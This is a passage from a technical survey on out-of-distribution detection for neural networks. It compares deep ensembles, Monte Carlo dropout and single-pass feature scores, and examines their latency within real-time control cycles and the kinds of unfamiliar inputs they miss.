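Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, doubted this interpretation when engineers choose the dropout rate without using the training data, because a sensible distribution over weights has to depend on those data. Their alternative, the deep ensemble, makes no Bayesian claim:

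1. Create $M$ networks of the same design with different random starting weights. They recommend $M = 5$.
2. Train each one separately on the whole training set, in a different random order.
3. Run the live input through all $M$ networks and average the probabilities.

Using an ensemble of $M$ networks multiplies the training compute, memory and number of passes by $M$. It also reduces errors. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

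Older ensemble methods give each member a random sample of the training data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this worsened their results. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) tested networks that outline structures in images. Ensembles whose members each trained on a different portion of the data were as accurate as deep ensembles but worse at identifying failed outlines. Under distribution shift, the differences were generally modest.

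Gillis and Trappenberg explain that networks trained separately from different starting weights tend to reach quite different solutions, whereas the random variants that dropout produces all stay close to one solution. Dropout therefore tends to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data.

### Separating ambiguity from lack of knowledge

Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

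$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and for two classes it peaks at about 0.69. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities $\bar p$. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes or members, so that only their disagreement remains:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)})$$

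Three cases with two passes each show the difference.

| First pass | Second pass | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the passes | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

In the top row, both passes split the probability between classes, as they might for a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data would not remove. In the middle row, each pass assigns nearly all the probability to a different class. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and training on similar examples could reduce it. Predictive entropy is the same in both cases, so a check that uses it can't distinguish an ambiguous familiar input from an unfamiliar one.

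The bottom row shows a weakness of mutual information. The two passes predict different classes, yet the measure is close to zero because both distributions are broad. Gillis and Trappenberg describe alternatives that compare the members pair by pair. One, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, responds more strongly to disagreement. But it has no upper limit, so a single class can dominate the score if one member assigns it almost no probability.

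A steering network outputs an angle, not class probabilities, so the calculation uses variances. Each ensemble member predicts an angle and a variance for it. The average of those variances represents noise in the data, and the variance of the predicted angles represents disagreement between members. If two networks predict −10° and +10°, each with a variance of 1, the averaged command is straight ahead, which neither network predicted, and the total variance is 1 + 100 = 101.

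Separating the two kinds of uncertainty can work well in simple settings. In a one-dimensional example by Mukhoti and colleagues, the mutual information of five networks was high only where there were no training data, while predictive entropy was also high where the classes overlapped. The separation can fail when the two kinds of uncertainty carry almost the same information. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.985 between them in a pretrained network, compared with 0.312 in one trained from scratch.

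### Do the extra passes detect more?

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of these methods under shift. For the tests on photographs, they distorted the images in 16 ways at five strengths and measured accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Both got worse for every method as the distortion grew. Ensembles of ten networks performed best under the stronger distortions, and ensembles of five gave most of the benefit.

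Dropout usually came second to ensembles. In a test on predicting advertisement clicks, however, dropout overtook ensembles on one measure of prediction quality once more than 60% of the categorical values had been randomised. A network with dropout only before the last layer did worse than an ordinary network on distorted photographs and on house numbers.

These experiments mostly measured how trustworthy the probabilities were, which is not quite the same as detecting OOD inputs. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) measured both. They trained one network design on CIFAR-10 in several ways, then tested it on images of house numbers and on heavily degraded CIFAR-10 images. Their results also include BatchEnsemble, a method described below that uses fewer resources.

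| Method | AUROC, house numbers | Average disagreement on house numbers | Calibration error, degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.893 | none | 0.323 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.884 | 0.122 | 0.251 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.924 | 0.277 | 0.206 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.888 | 0.010 | 0.308 |

Dropout improved calibration but not OOD detection. The ensemble improved both, although the 95% confidence intervals for its AUROC and the single network's overlap slightly. But when *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) tested classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative, dropout improved only OOD detection.

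However, a plain softmax score is a weak baseline. Mukhoti and colleagues also compared ensembles with stronger single-pass methods. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Score | Passes | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 1 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| SNGP | 1 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
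| DDU | 1 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 5 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 5 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

An ensemble of five networks clearly beat softmax but only roughly matched DDU. Mutual information had no consistent advantage over predictive entropy, probably because these benchmarks contain few ambiguous images. Sjögren and Trygg similarly found that DIME matched 30 dropout passes.

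Newer comparisons don't settle whether ensembles are better than single-pass methods. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) found ensembles best at OOD detection, with dropout a reasonable choice where training several networks is impractical. But it left out energy and Mahalanobis scores, the obvious single-pass competitors. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) introduced a single-pass method, MoDEX, which scored 91.6 out of 100 at detecting house numbers, against 84.8 for an ensemble of five networks. The two were almost equal on CIFAR-100, and the ensemble was slightly better at identifying misclassified images.

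*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) added variation to ensembles by replacing each member with a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of possible weights instead of one set. In small ensembles, this improved both OOD detection and performance on familiar data. With 10 or 20 members, it still improved detection but made performance on familiar data worse.

An ensemble is easier to justify when engineers also want more accurate predictions and more reliable probabilities. If they only need to detect new kinds of object, a good feature score from a single pass often works about as well.

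### Is disagreement the useful part?

An ensemble's predictive entropy can rise because its members disagree or because each member is individually less certain. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues separated the two effects in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), using a measure of uncertainty that splits exactly into the variance between members and the members' average uncertainty.

The ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images. Abe and colleagues then compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were, on average, equally uncertain. The extra disagreement almost vanished, and the remaining differences were either at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. The pattern held for ten sets of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. On such images, disagreement adds little information beyond the members' own probabilities.

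Abe and colleagues also found that a single larger network could match an ensemble's performance under shift. Ovadia and colleagues had doubled the width of their networks and seen no such improvement under medium or strong distortion. The results may conflict because Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on ordinary test images. Their shifted images showed the same classes as the training data, so the result is much less informative about unfamiliar classes, such as the dog that the Cityscapes network had no label for.

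### Why members can agree on an unfamiliar input

Multi-pass methods measure disagreement among members, without comparing the input with the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that this works only if the members respond differently from one another to unfamiliar inputs. Members that have learned nearly the same function will agree even when they are all wrong.

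An unfamiliar input may resemble a training class. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. Its members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

Ensemble members can also agree because they share a design. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) trained an ensemble of ReLU networks to predict a quantity that falls with the square of the distance from a centre, then tested it at distances outside the training range. Far from the data, a ReLU network continues in a straight line, and all the members went in the same direction. Their average error was a large 2.42, but they barely disagreed. Different starting weights can't remove an error that comes from the shared design.

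Disagreement also tends to shrink as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, explains this with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. If two networks output (0.99, 0.01) and two output (0.01, 0.99), their mutual information is 0.64. If each network is then averaged with one of the opposite kind, both pairs output (0.5, 0.5), and the disagreement between the pairs is zero. Kirsch suggests that a wide network averages over many internal parts in a similar way, so the differences between those parts would not show in its output.

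The experiments give stronger evidence that disagreement shrinks than they do for the explanation. Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into ensembles of increasing size. As the ensembles grew, disagreement between them on images of house numbers fell sharply, and the AUROC slowly fell. Disagreement also shrank in wider digit classifiers, but the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing rose slightly. Less disagreement therefore doesn't always mean worse detection, but a disagreement threshold chosen for a small network may be far too high for a large one.

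One response is to train the ensemble members to disagree. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes an earlier method that rewards members for answering correctly on the training data and differently from each other on a separate set of unlabelled OOD examples. It then proposes a version that doesn't need the separate set.

### Keeping the benefit with fewer passes

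**Shared weights.** BatchEnsemble gives every member the same large weight matrix $W$ and adjusts it with two short vectors per member:

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^{\top})$$

The symbol $\circ$ means that corresponding entries are multiplied. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five members need about 1.01 million weights instead of 5 million, and all five members can run in one batched pass. However, Zamyatin and colleagues found the members almost identical, which explains why their disagreement was only 0.010. They caution that the original BatchEnsemble experiments used larger networks and longer training.

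Another design computes the features once, in a shared body, and sends them to several output layers, or "heads". The heads can differ only in how they map those features to outputs, so their disagreement can't reveal an unfamiliar input if feature collapse has given it features like those of familiar inputs. Branching earlier in the network allows more variety but repeats more of the computation.

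In **distillation**, engineers train one network to reproduce an ensemble's output. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested this as a way to save memory but did not test it. A network that copied only the average would lose the information about disagreement. For example, the top two rows of the table of passes have the same average but different spreads. The new network would also have to learn the spread, using inputs on which the ensemble's members differ.

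Some methods replace random passes with a closed-form approximation. The last-layer Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian distribution around a trained network's last-layer weights, using the curvature of the training loss to set its width. A formula then estimates the average prediction over that distribution. The method needs no retraining, but like an ensemble with a shared body, it ignores uncertainty in the features.

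Gillis and Trappenberg rate these options for OOD detection. "High" means comparable to a deep ensemble, and "low" means close to or below plain softmax.

| Method | Training runs | Passes per input | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | $M$ | $M$ | High |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | $T$ | Medium |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 | 1, batched | Low |
| Several heads on a shared body | 1 | 1, batched | Low to medium |
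| Last-layer Laplace | No extra run | 1 | Low |
| DUQ and DDU | 1 | 1 | High |

The rating for shared bodies rests mainly on the design, not on direct tests. The rating for dropout is more favorable than Zamyatin and colleagues' results suggest.

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) compares methods that output a range of probabilities for each class instead of a single value. Its results show that using less computation can reduce detection performance. In detecting house numbers, the paper's one-network method scored 0.885, while the best five-network method scored 0.943, and 0.953 with ten networks. But another five-member method, built from Bayesian networks, scored 0.843.

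## How long does each check take, and does it fit the control cycle?

Engineers who call a check "fast" may mean that its mean delay over many inputs is short (average latency), that its longest possible delay is short (worst-case latency), or that the system processes many inputs per second (throughput).

A controller has to act in every cycle, so the network and its check must finish in time even in the worst case. Suppose they together take 16 ms in 999 cycles out of 1,000 and 80 ms in the remaining one. The average is about 16 ms, but with a 50 ms control cycle the system misses a deadline about once every 50 seconds.

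Throughput can be even more misleading. A graphics processor (GPU) is most efficient when it processes many inputs as a batch. If it takes 400 ms to process a batch of 200 images, its throughput is 500 images per second, or 2 ms per image. But no image has a result until the full 400 ms have passed, and a camera that delivers one image per 50 ms cycle takes 10 seconds to fill the batch. A time per image is therefore useful for control only if it was measured with the software processing one image at a time.

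A check's worst-case time is hard to establish because other programs compete for the processor and memory, and the chip slows down when it gets hot. The worst case may be longer than the longest delay measured in testing. Engineers therefore leave a margin and decide in advance what happens when a check doesn't finish. The cautious choice is to treat the input as if the check had flagged it.

### A worked budget

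Suppose a vehicle travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a 50 ms control cycle, so it covers one metre per cycle. Its network takes 15 ms per forward pass. For simplicity, we assume that this time never varies and that the chip runs one pass at a time.

| Design | Calculation | Time to result | Distance travelled | Meets the 50 ms deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 15 ms | 15 ms | 0.3 m | Yes |
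| Network and a feature check | 15 + 1 ms | 16 ms | 0.32 m | Yes |
| Ensemble of five networks | 5 × 15 ms | 75 ms | 1.5 m | No |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 30 full passes | 30 × 15 ms | 450 ms | 9 m | No |

The dropout check takes nine control cycles. In that time, the vehicle either acts on several unchecked outputs or drives nine metres without a new output.

The same 50 ms must also cover reading the camera, planning and sending commands. If those take 25 ms, 25 ms remain for the network and its check. That is still enough for the feature check, but not for a second pass through the network.

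Some designs avoid part of the delay. If a network applies dropout only before its last layer, the software can compute the features once and repeat only the last step, although Ovadia and colleagues found that this version detected less. A check that needs only the raw image, such as an autoencoder, can run at the same time as the main network if the hardware has enough capacity for both. Other designs add delay. For example, an alarm that requires three flagged images in a row comes two cycles later than one triggered by the first.

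The table suggests a simple rule, that more passes mean more delay. Measurements show exceptions in both directions.

### Single-pass checks can be slow

DUQ, the classifier with one centroid per class, fits the rule. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) reported that it was about 25% slower than an ordinary network and about four times as fast as an ensemble of five. These figures are consistent if the ensemble's members run one after another, since 5 ÷ 1.25 = 4.

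A segmentation study from the same year found the reverse. A check based on Mahalanobis distance took 72.5 seconds, while Monte Carlo dropout took 33.5 seconds. A segmentation network labels every pixel, so a distance check may have to repeat its calculation at many positions.

A forward pass is only part of the computation. Lee and colleagues counted the extra arithmetic and stored data that several checks need when applied to an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, a common convolutional network.

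| Check | Extra arithmetic, as a share of one forward pass | Stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Below 0.0001% | None |
| DART | 0.02% | 0.04 MB |
| ViM | 0.06% | 8.6 MB |
| Nearest neighbours | 64% | 10,495 MB |
| Mahalanobis, newer variant (MDS++) | 113% | 25 MB |
| ODIN | 300% | Almost none |

The nearest-neighbour check stores 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, about 10.5 GB in total. The chip has to read all of it to check one input. At 100 GB per second, the reading alone takes 105 ms, more than two control cycles. Processing 200 images in a batch spreads that time across them, but a single live image takes the full 105 ms. Keeping a random 1% of the training features would cut the reading time to about 1 ms, though the remaining examples might no longer cover the familiar region densely enough.

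The Mahalanobis figure has a different cause and an easier remedy. The check measures the distance to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Done directly, each distance requires multiplying the features by a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, so the 1,000 distances together need more arithmetic than the network itself. When all classes share one covariance matrix $C$, the squared distance can be rewritten as

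$$(h-\mu_k)^{\top} C^{-1} (h-\mu_k) = \lVert Lh - L\mu_k \rVert^2, \qquad L^{\top}L = C^{-1}$$

Engineers can compute $L\mu_k$ for every class before deployment. The live check then multiplies the features by $L$ once and compares the result with 1,000 stored vectors. This gives the same distances and reduces the extra arithmetic to about 0.2% of a forward pass. A check may therefore be slow more because of its implementation than because of the method.

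Operation counts are only a rough guide to time, because they leave out the time spent reading from memory and starting each calculation. In *Gradient Short-Circuit*, Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) measured time directly on a network trained on CIFAR-100, processing one input at a time. The energy score took 1.05 times as long as the softmax check, ODIN 3.05 times, Mahalanobis distance 3.15 times and nearest neighbours 4.63 times. The Mahalanobis time probably includes the original method's gradient step, because it is so close to ODIN's.

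If these ratios carried over to the 15 ms network, the total time would be about 16 ms with the energy score, 47 ms with Mahalanobis distance and 69 ms with nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour check would miss the deadline even though it uses only one forward pass. The ratios are averages and will differ on other networks and chips, so it is safer to use them to reject a check than to approve one.

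Gu and colleagues also show how to save a pass. Their own check finds the 5% of features to which the top logit is most sensitive and sets them to zero. It then computes the energy from the changed logits, on the theory that an unfamiliar input often owes its high score to a few such features. Running the changed features $F'$ through the rest of the network would give the new logits exactly. The check estimates them instead from the original features $F$ and logits $z$:

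$$z' \approx z + (\nabla_F z)^{\top}(F' - F)$$

This shortcut reduced the method's running time from 3.78 to 1.98 times that of a softmax check. The method is still slower because it has to compute gradients.

Extra computation doesn't always improve detection. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a score that first moves an input's features towards the training classes in small steps. They tried 1, 3 and 10 steps and reported the best result. On CIFAR-10, the steps raised the AUROC by at most half a percentage point over taking no steps. On ImageNet, they lowered it by 1.6 points for images similar to the training classes and 3.1 points for less similar ones.

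### The cost of waiting for a batch

Lee and colleagues' DART has the smallest overhead in the table apart from softmax. It keeps two average feature vectors, one for familiar inputs and one for unfamiliar ones, and updates both from the live stream. A new input's score depends on which average it is closer to.

In the main experiments, DART received images in batches of 200, half of them unfamiliar. The speed comparison also used such batches, so it measured throughput. Lee and colleagues also tested a version that handles one image at a time, after a warm-up of up to 200 images, again half unfamiliar. On an ImageNet network with the longest warm-up, this version's AUROC was 0.92 for pictures of textures, compared with 0.98 in batches, and 0.76 for pictures of places, compared with 0.96. A vehicle that starts its day on familiar roads would have no unfamiliar images for the warm-up.

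### Parallel passes can be nearly free

The 450 ms for dropout in the worked budget is based on the chip running 30 passes in sequence. The passes don't depend on one another, so a GPU can instead process 30 copies of the input as one batch. In 2018, researchers ran 128 dropout samples as a single batch for a steering network.

A more recent example comes from Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. Their check, ROSS, is meant to withstand adversarial attacks, in which someone makes tiny deliberate changes to an image to fool the system. It works in four steps:

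1. Make 25 copies of the input and add different random noise to each.
2. Run all the copies through the network and compute an existing score for each, such as softmax or energy, oriented so that familiar inputs score higher.
3. Find the median score $m$ and the median absolute deviation $d$, which measures how far the scores typically lie from the median.
4. Raise the score if the median is high and the scores are stable.

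The last step uses the formula

$$S(x) = \min(S_{95}, m) + \max(0,\, m - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{d}\right)$$

Here $S_{95}$ is the value that 95% of familiar inputs exceed, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for stability. With $S_{95} = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, an input with a median of 3 and a deviation of 0.01 scores 8. If its deviation is 0.5, it scores 3.1. An input with a median of 1 gets no bonus and scores 1, however stable it is, because some very unfamiliar images produce steady but low scores.

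Stoica and colleagues timed ROSS on 100 CIFAR-10 images with an RTX 4060 Ti, a desktop GPU. The softmax check took about 9.6 ms per image and ROSS about 11.4 ms. Running 25 passes in sequence would have taken about 240 ms. Using only five copies changed the AUROC under attack by less than one percentage point, so a slower chip could avoid most of the extra work.

The benefit of ROSS depends on whether inputs are attacked. The tested attacks changed each pixel by at most 4 steps out of 255 to make unfamiliar images look familiar. They reduced the AUROC of an entropy-based score to 0.24, while ROSS using the same score reached 0.72. But the noise hides detail in ordinary images. Without an attack, ROSS had an AUROC of 0.85 at the recommended noise level and 0.91 with a quarter as much noise.

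### When parallel passes stop being free

A simple model explains why the 24 extra passes cost so little. The time for a batch of $n$ copies is roughly

$$T(n) = a + bn$$

where $a$ is a fixed cost, such as starting each layer's calculation, and $b$ is the cost of each copy. The ROSS measurements give $a \approx 9.5$ ms and $b \approx 0.08$ ms. CIFAR-10 images measure only 32 × 32 pixels, so one image probably leaves most of a desktop GPU idle, and the extra copies use that idle capacity.

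A larger camera image can keep the whole chip busy. Suppose the 15 ms network has a fixed cost of 14 ms and needs 1 ms per copy. Thirty dropout passes in one batch then take 44 ms, just within the 50 ms cycle. If the fixed time is 3 ms and each copy needs 12 ms, the same batch takes 363 ms. A single image takes 15 ms in both cases, so engineers can't tell from that time which case applies and have to time the full batch on the vehicle's own chip.

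That test also has to include the other software sharing the GPU, which in a driving computer may find lanes, detect pedestrians and estimate distances. The GPU may have spare capacity when the steering network runs alone but not once the other programs start, and the batch may then delay those programs too. Stoica and colleagues therefore limit their claim that the added latency is negligible to "users with capable GPUs".

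Parallel passes also take more memory, because the chip has to hold the intermediate values of all the copies at once. Running 25 copies still takes 25 times the arithmetic, so energy use can rise much more than the delay. This matters for a small drone, whose computer and motors share a battery. Dropout and ROSS reuse one set of weights, while a deep ensemble has to store and read a separate set for each member.

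### Checks on microcontrollers

A check may not fit in the memory of a microcontroller, the small, cheap kind of chip found in sensors and appliances. *SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) presents a single-pass check designed for such chips. It assumes that a familiar input changes predictably as it passes from one layer to the next.

The method attaches small predictors at two points in the network. Each one receives a compressed summary of one layer's values and predicts the mean and spread of every value in the next layer. The predictors learn from the training data without extra labels. At prediction time, the check compares the actual values $a_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ with the predicted means $\mu_\ell$ and spreads $\sigma_\ell$:

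$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{w_\ell}{d_\ell} \sum_{i=1}^{d_\ell} \left(\frac{a_{\ell,i} - \mu_{\ell,i}}{\sigma_{\ell,i}}\right)^2$$

Here $d_\ell$ is the number of values in the layer, and the weights $w_\ell$ add up to 1. Suppose a layer has two values, with predicted means of 3 and 5 and spreads of 1 and 2. Actual values of 4 and 9 then lie one and two spreads from their means, so the layer contributes (1² + 2²) / 2 = 2.5 before weighting.

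Several design choices keep the check's running time short and steady. The predictors use 8-bit integers and look up exponentials in a small stored table instead of calculating them, which is slow. The check keeps no history and performs the same operations for every input, so its worst-case running time is easier to estimate. Lamaakal and colleagues put the extra arithmetic at typically less than 2% of the network's own.

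They compared SNAP-UQ with a plain network that computes softmax and entropy, a deep ensemble, and an early-exit ensemble. An early-exit ensemble adds output layers partway through one network and combines their predictions. The tasks were recognising spoken commands and classifying CIFAR-10 images. Each cell gives average latency and peak working memory.

| Microcontroller and task | Plain network | Early-exit ensemble | Deep ensemble | SNAP-UQ |
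|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, speech | 60 ms, 84 KB | 85 ms, 132 KB | 70 ms, 108 KB | 52 ms, 70 KB |
| Larger, images | 95 ms, 128 KB | 110 ms, 190 KB | 125 ms, 176 KB | 83 ms, 120 KB |
| Smaller, speech | 170 ms, 60 KB | 240 ms, 104 KB | 200 ms, 86 KB | 113 ms, 51 KB |
| Smaller, images | 260 ms, 92 KB | Did not fit | Did not fit | 178 ms, 85 KB |

Neither ensemble for images fitted in the smaller chip's memory, so their speed there was irrelevant. For spoken commands, the early-exit ensemble used 8.6 millijoules per command on that chip, compared with 6.0 for the plain network.

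SNAP-UQ appears to be faster than a network with almost no check. Adding a check can't speed up a network, so the team probably compiled the SNAP-UQ version with more optimisation, merging several calculations into one. That also makes the size of its lead over the ensembles doubtful. The deep ensembles were only 17 to 32% slower than the plain network. Several full-size copies run in sequence would have taken at least twice as long, so these ensembles must have needed much less computation than the ones in the worked budget.

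Each latency is an average of 1,000 runs with interrupts disabled, so signals from other devices could not pause the computation. This makes the comparison fair but removes a common cause of delay in working systems. Even so, every version in the table, including the plain network, took longer than 50 ms, which makes chips like these better suited to slower tasks than steering a car.

SNAP-UQ detected out-of-distribution inputs well despite its low overhead. When the CIFAR-10 network received images of house numbers, SNAP-UQ had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the deep ensemble and 0.88 for the plain network. A variant of ODIN scored slightly higher, at 0.95.

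### Running extra models only on doubtful inputs

A cascade tries to get the benefit of several models without paying for them on every input. It runs a cheap model first and stops there if the result looks clear. Otherwise, it runs more models. An early-exit network applies the same idea within one model, by stopping at an output layer partway through if that layer is confident enough. (The early-exit ensemble in the table is different, because it combines the answers of its exits.)

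Cascades reduce average latency but not the worst case. In the worked budget, suppose the vehicle runs its network and feature check in 16 ms, then runs four more networks one after another, at 15 ms each, when the check flags an input as doubtful. A doubtful input then takes 16 + 4 × 15 = 76 ms and misses the deadline. If 5% of inputs are doubtful, the average is only 19 ms and does not reveal the missed deadlines.

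Missed deadlines also come in clusters. When a vehicle enters fog, many images in a row may look doubtful. If half the images do, the average time rises to 46 ms, and the vehicle misses half its deadlines in the conditions for which its engineers added the extra models. Engineers who measure the average only in clear weather would not see this problem.

A safer design limits the number of extra models so that the slowest path fits. Two more networks bring the total to 46 ms, which meets the deadline if everything else in the cycle takes no more than 4 ms altogether. The vehicle could then run all three networks every time and still meet the deadline, so the cascade only saves energy and frees the chip for other work on easy inputs. Alternatively, the software can stop the extra models when time runs out and flag the input. This protects the deadline but causes more false alarms when the chip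 is busy.

The first stage can also make mistakes that the later models can't correct, because the inputs never reach them. If the first stage uses softmax confidence, an unfamiliar input with a confident prediction leaves the cascade early. This could happen with the digit classifier that was so confident about random noise. Lamaakal and colleagues similarly object that the softmax signals used in early-exit methods are unreliable on corrupted inputs. A feature score may work better as a first stage, but it too would pass on only the inputs it scores as unusual.

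### Designing a detector to meet a deadline

Researchers designed most of the methods so far for detection performance and measured the time afterwards. *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran, 2022) treats accuracy and response time as joint requirements from the start. Its detectors use variational autoencoders, which compress each input into a probability distribution instead of a single point. Engineers can speed up such a detector without changing the main network.

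Their method adjusts three parts of the system:

1. **Preprocessing.** The software has to prepare each camera image before the detector can use it. A smaller image, for example, takes less time to process but contains less detail. A genetic algorithm searches the possible settings by testing many combinations, keeping the best and recombining them.
2. **Number format.** Quantisation stores the network's numbers with fewer bits, which can save time and memory but may weaken detection. The engineer picks the version with the best balance between robustness and response time.
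3. **Scheduling.** The method identifies several ways to divide the work into tasks under the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of software for connecting a robot's components. Splitting the work lets tasks overlap, but each split adds the delay of passing data between them.

Yuhas and colleagues tested the method with two existing detectors on two embedded computers. It drastically cut response time relative to an unoptimised detector, with comparable accuracy. The gain came from parts of the system that comparisons of OOD scores usually leave out, and it did not require a new score.

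Quantisation changes the detector's output, so a threshold set on the full-precision version may produce a different false alarm rate on the robot. Engineers need to set the threshold again using the final software on the final chip.

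## Which unfamiliar inputs do the checks miss?

A check can flag only inputs that are unusual in the quantity it measures. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that most checks measure the wrong quantity. Feature scores measure distance from the training features, and output scores, such as softmax or energy, measure uncertainty about the label. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, so Li and colleagues looked for out-of-distribution inputs that score as normal and in-distribution inputs that score as unusual.

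### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Researchers trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with about 95% accuracy. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Fur and four legs are enough to tell a cat from a truck, and dogs have both. The network was trained without methods such as SNGP, which aim to prevent this kind of feature collapse.

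The ImageNet tests are stronger evidence than tests on a network with three classes, where failures are easier to produce. Li and colleagues tested four ImageNet networks on three sets of unfamiliar images: textures, wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which shows classes that ImageNet's 1,000 labels leave out. For each network and image set, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real check can't do this because it would need the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with that advantage, the classifier could not cleanly separate the harder sets from the familiar images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might do better.

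Ordinary checks performed much worse than this classifier, partly because they use every feature direction, including many that don't help. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the combined familiar and unfamiliar features, and kept whichever number of them (32 to 256) gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions depend on the kind of unfamiliar input, so an engineer who doesn't know what kind will arrive can't know which directions to keep. In one vision transformer, keeping the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made it much worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist images.

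Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured a similar gap with a check that switches off parts of a network and records how the features respond. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated the two with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. No check fitted only to familiar data closed the gap.

### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

Output scores have the same problem because the network computes its logits from its features. If a dog's features match a cat's, its logits will too. Output scores also don't reliably distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one label, and networks are less certain about them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was around 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped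 patterns as about familiar photographs, and the output scores did little better than guessing at telling them apart.

Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on the three unfamiliar sets, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the softmax score missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar images, while entropy, energy and the largest logit each missed over 60%.

Miss rates were also high in language. A network that judges whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag as unfamiliar about 95% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. This is less alarming than it looks because SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so the network may well answer many of its examples correctly.

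### Do the usual remedies work?

**Ensembles.** Li and colleagues argue that unlimited familiar data would remove doubt about which network is right, and therefore the disagreement between networks, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They tested this with a last-layer Laplace approximation for three classes. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a single network.

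This experiment did not include a deep ensemble. The Laplace method keeps the features fixed, whereas separately trained networks can learn different features, and their predictions may continue to differ on unfamiliar inputs. The argument shows that disagreement between predictions is different from unfamiliarity, but it doesn't establish that deep ensembles get worse with more data.

The checks improve with larger models, but slowly. On ImageNet-OOD, the softmax score missed 77% of images with a ResNet-50 and 56% with the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data. Even with DINOv2's features, the linear classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect. A few other networks improved abruptly because their pre-training data included the collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes, so its classes were not new to them.

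**Outlier exposure** trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly on a set of stand-in outliers. In a CIFAR-10 test, it improved the detection of most new kinds of image, but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the stand-ins. It also lowered accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed, which makes it a poor choice for a vehicle that must recognize familiar objects in fog.

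Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, reports a better result with a related approach. On photographs of plant diseases, fine-tuning a network with an energy-based method improved detection and preserved accuracy on familiar images. However, preserving accuracy on familiar images is a milder test than preserving it under distribution shift.

Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and added an extra class for anything else, with cups and skyscrapers as its training examples. The network assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

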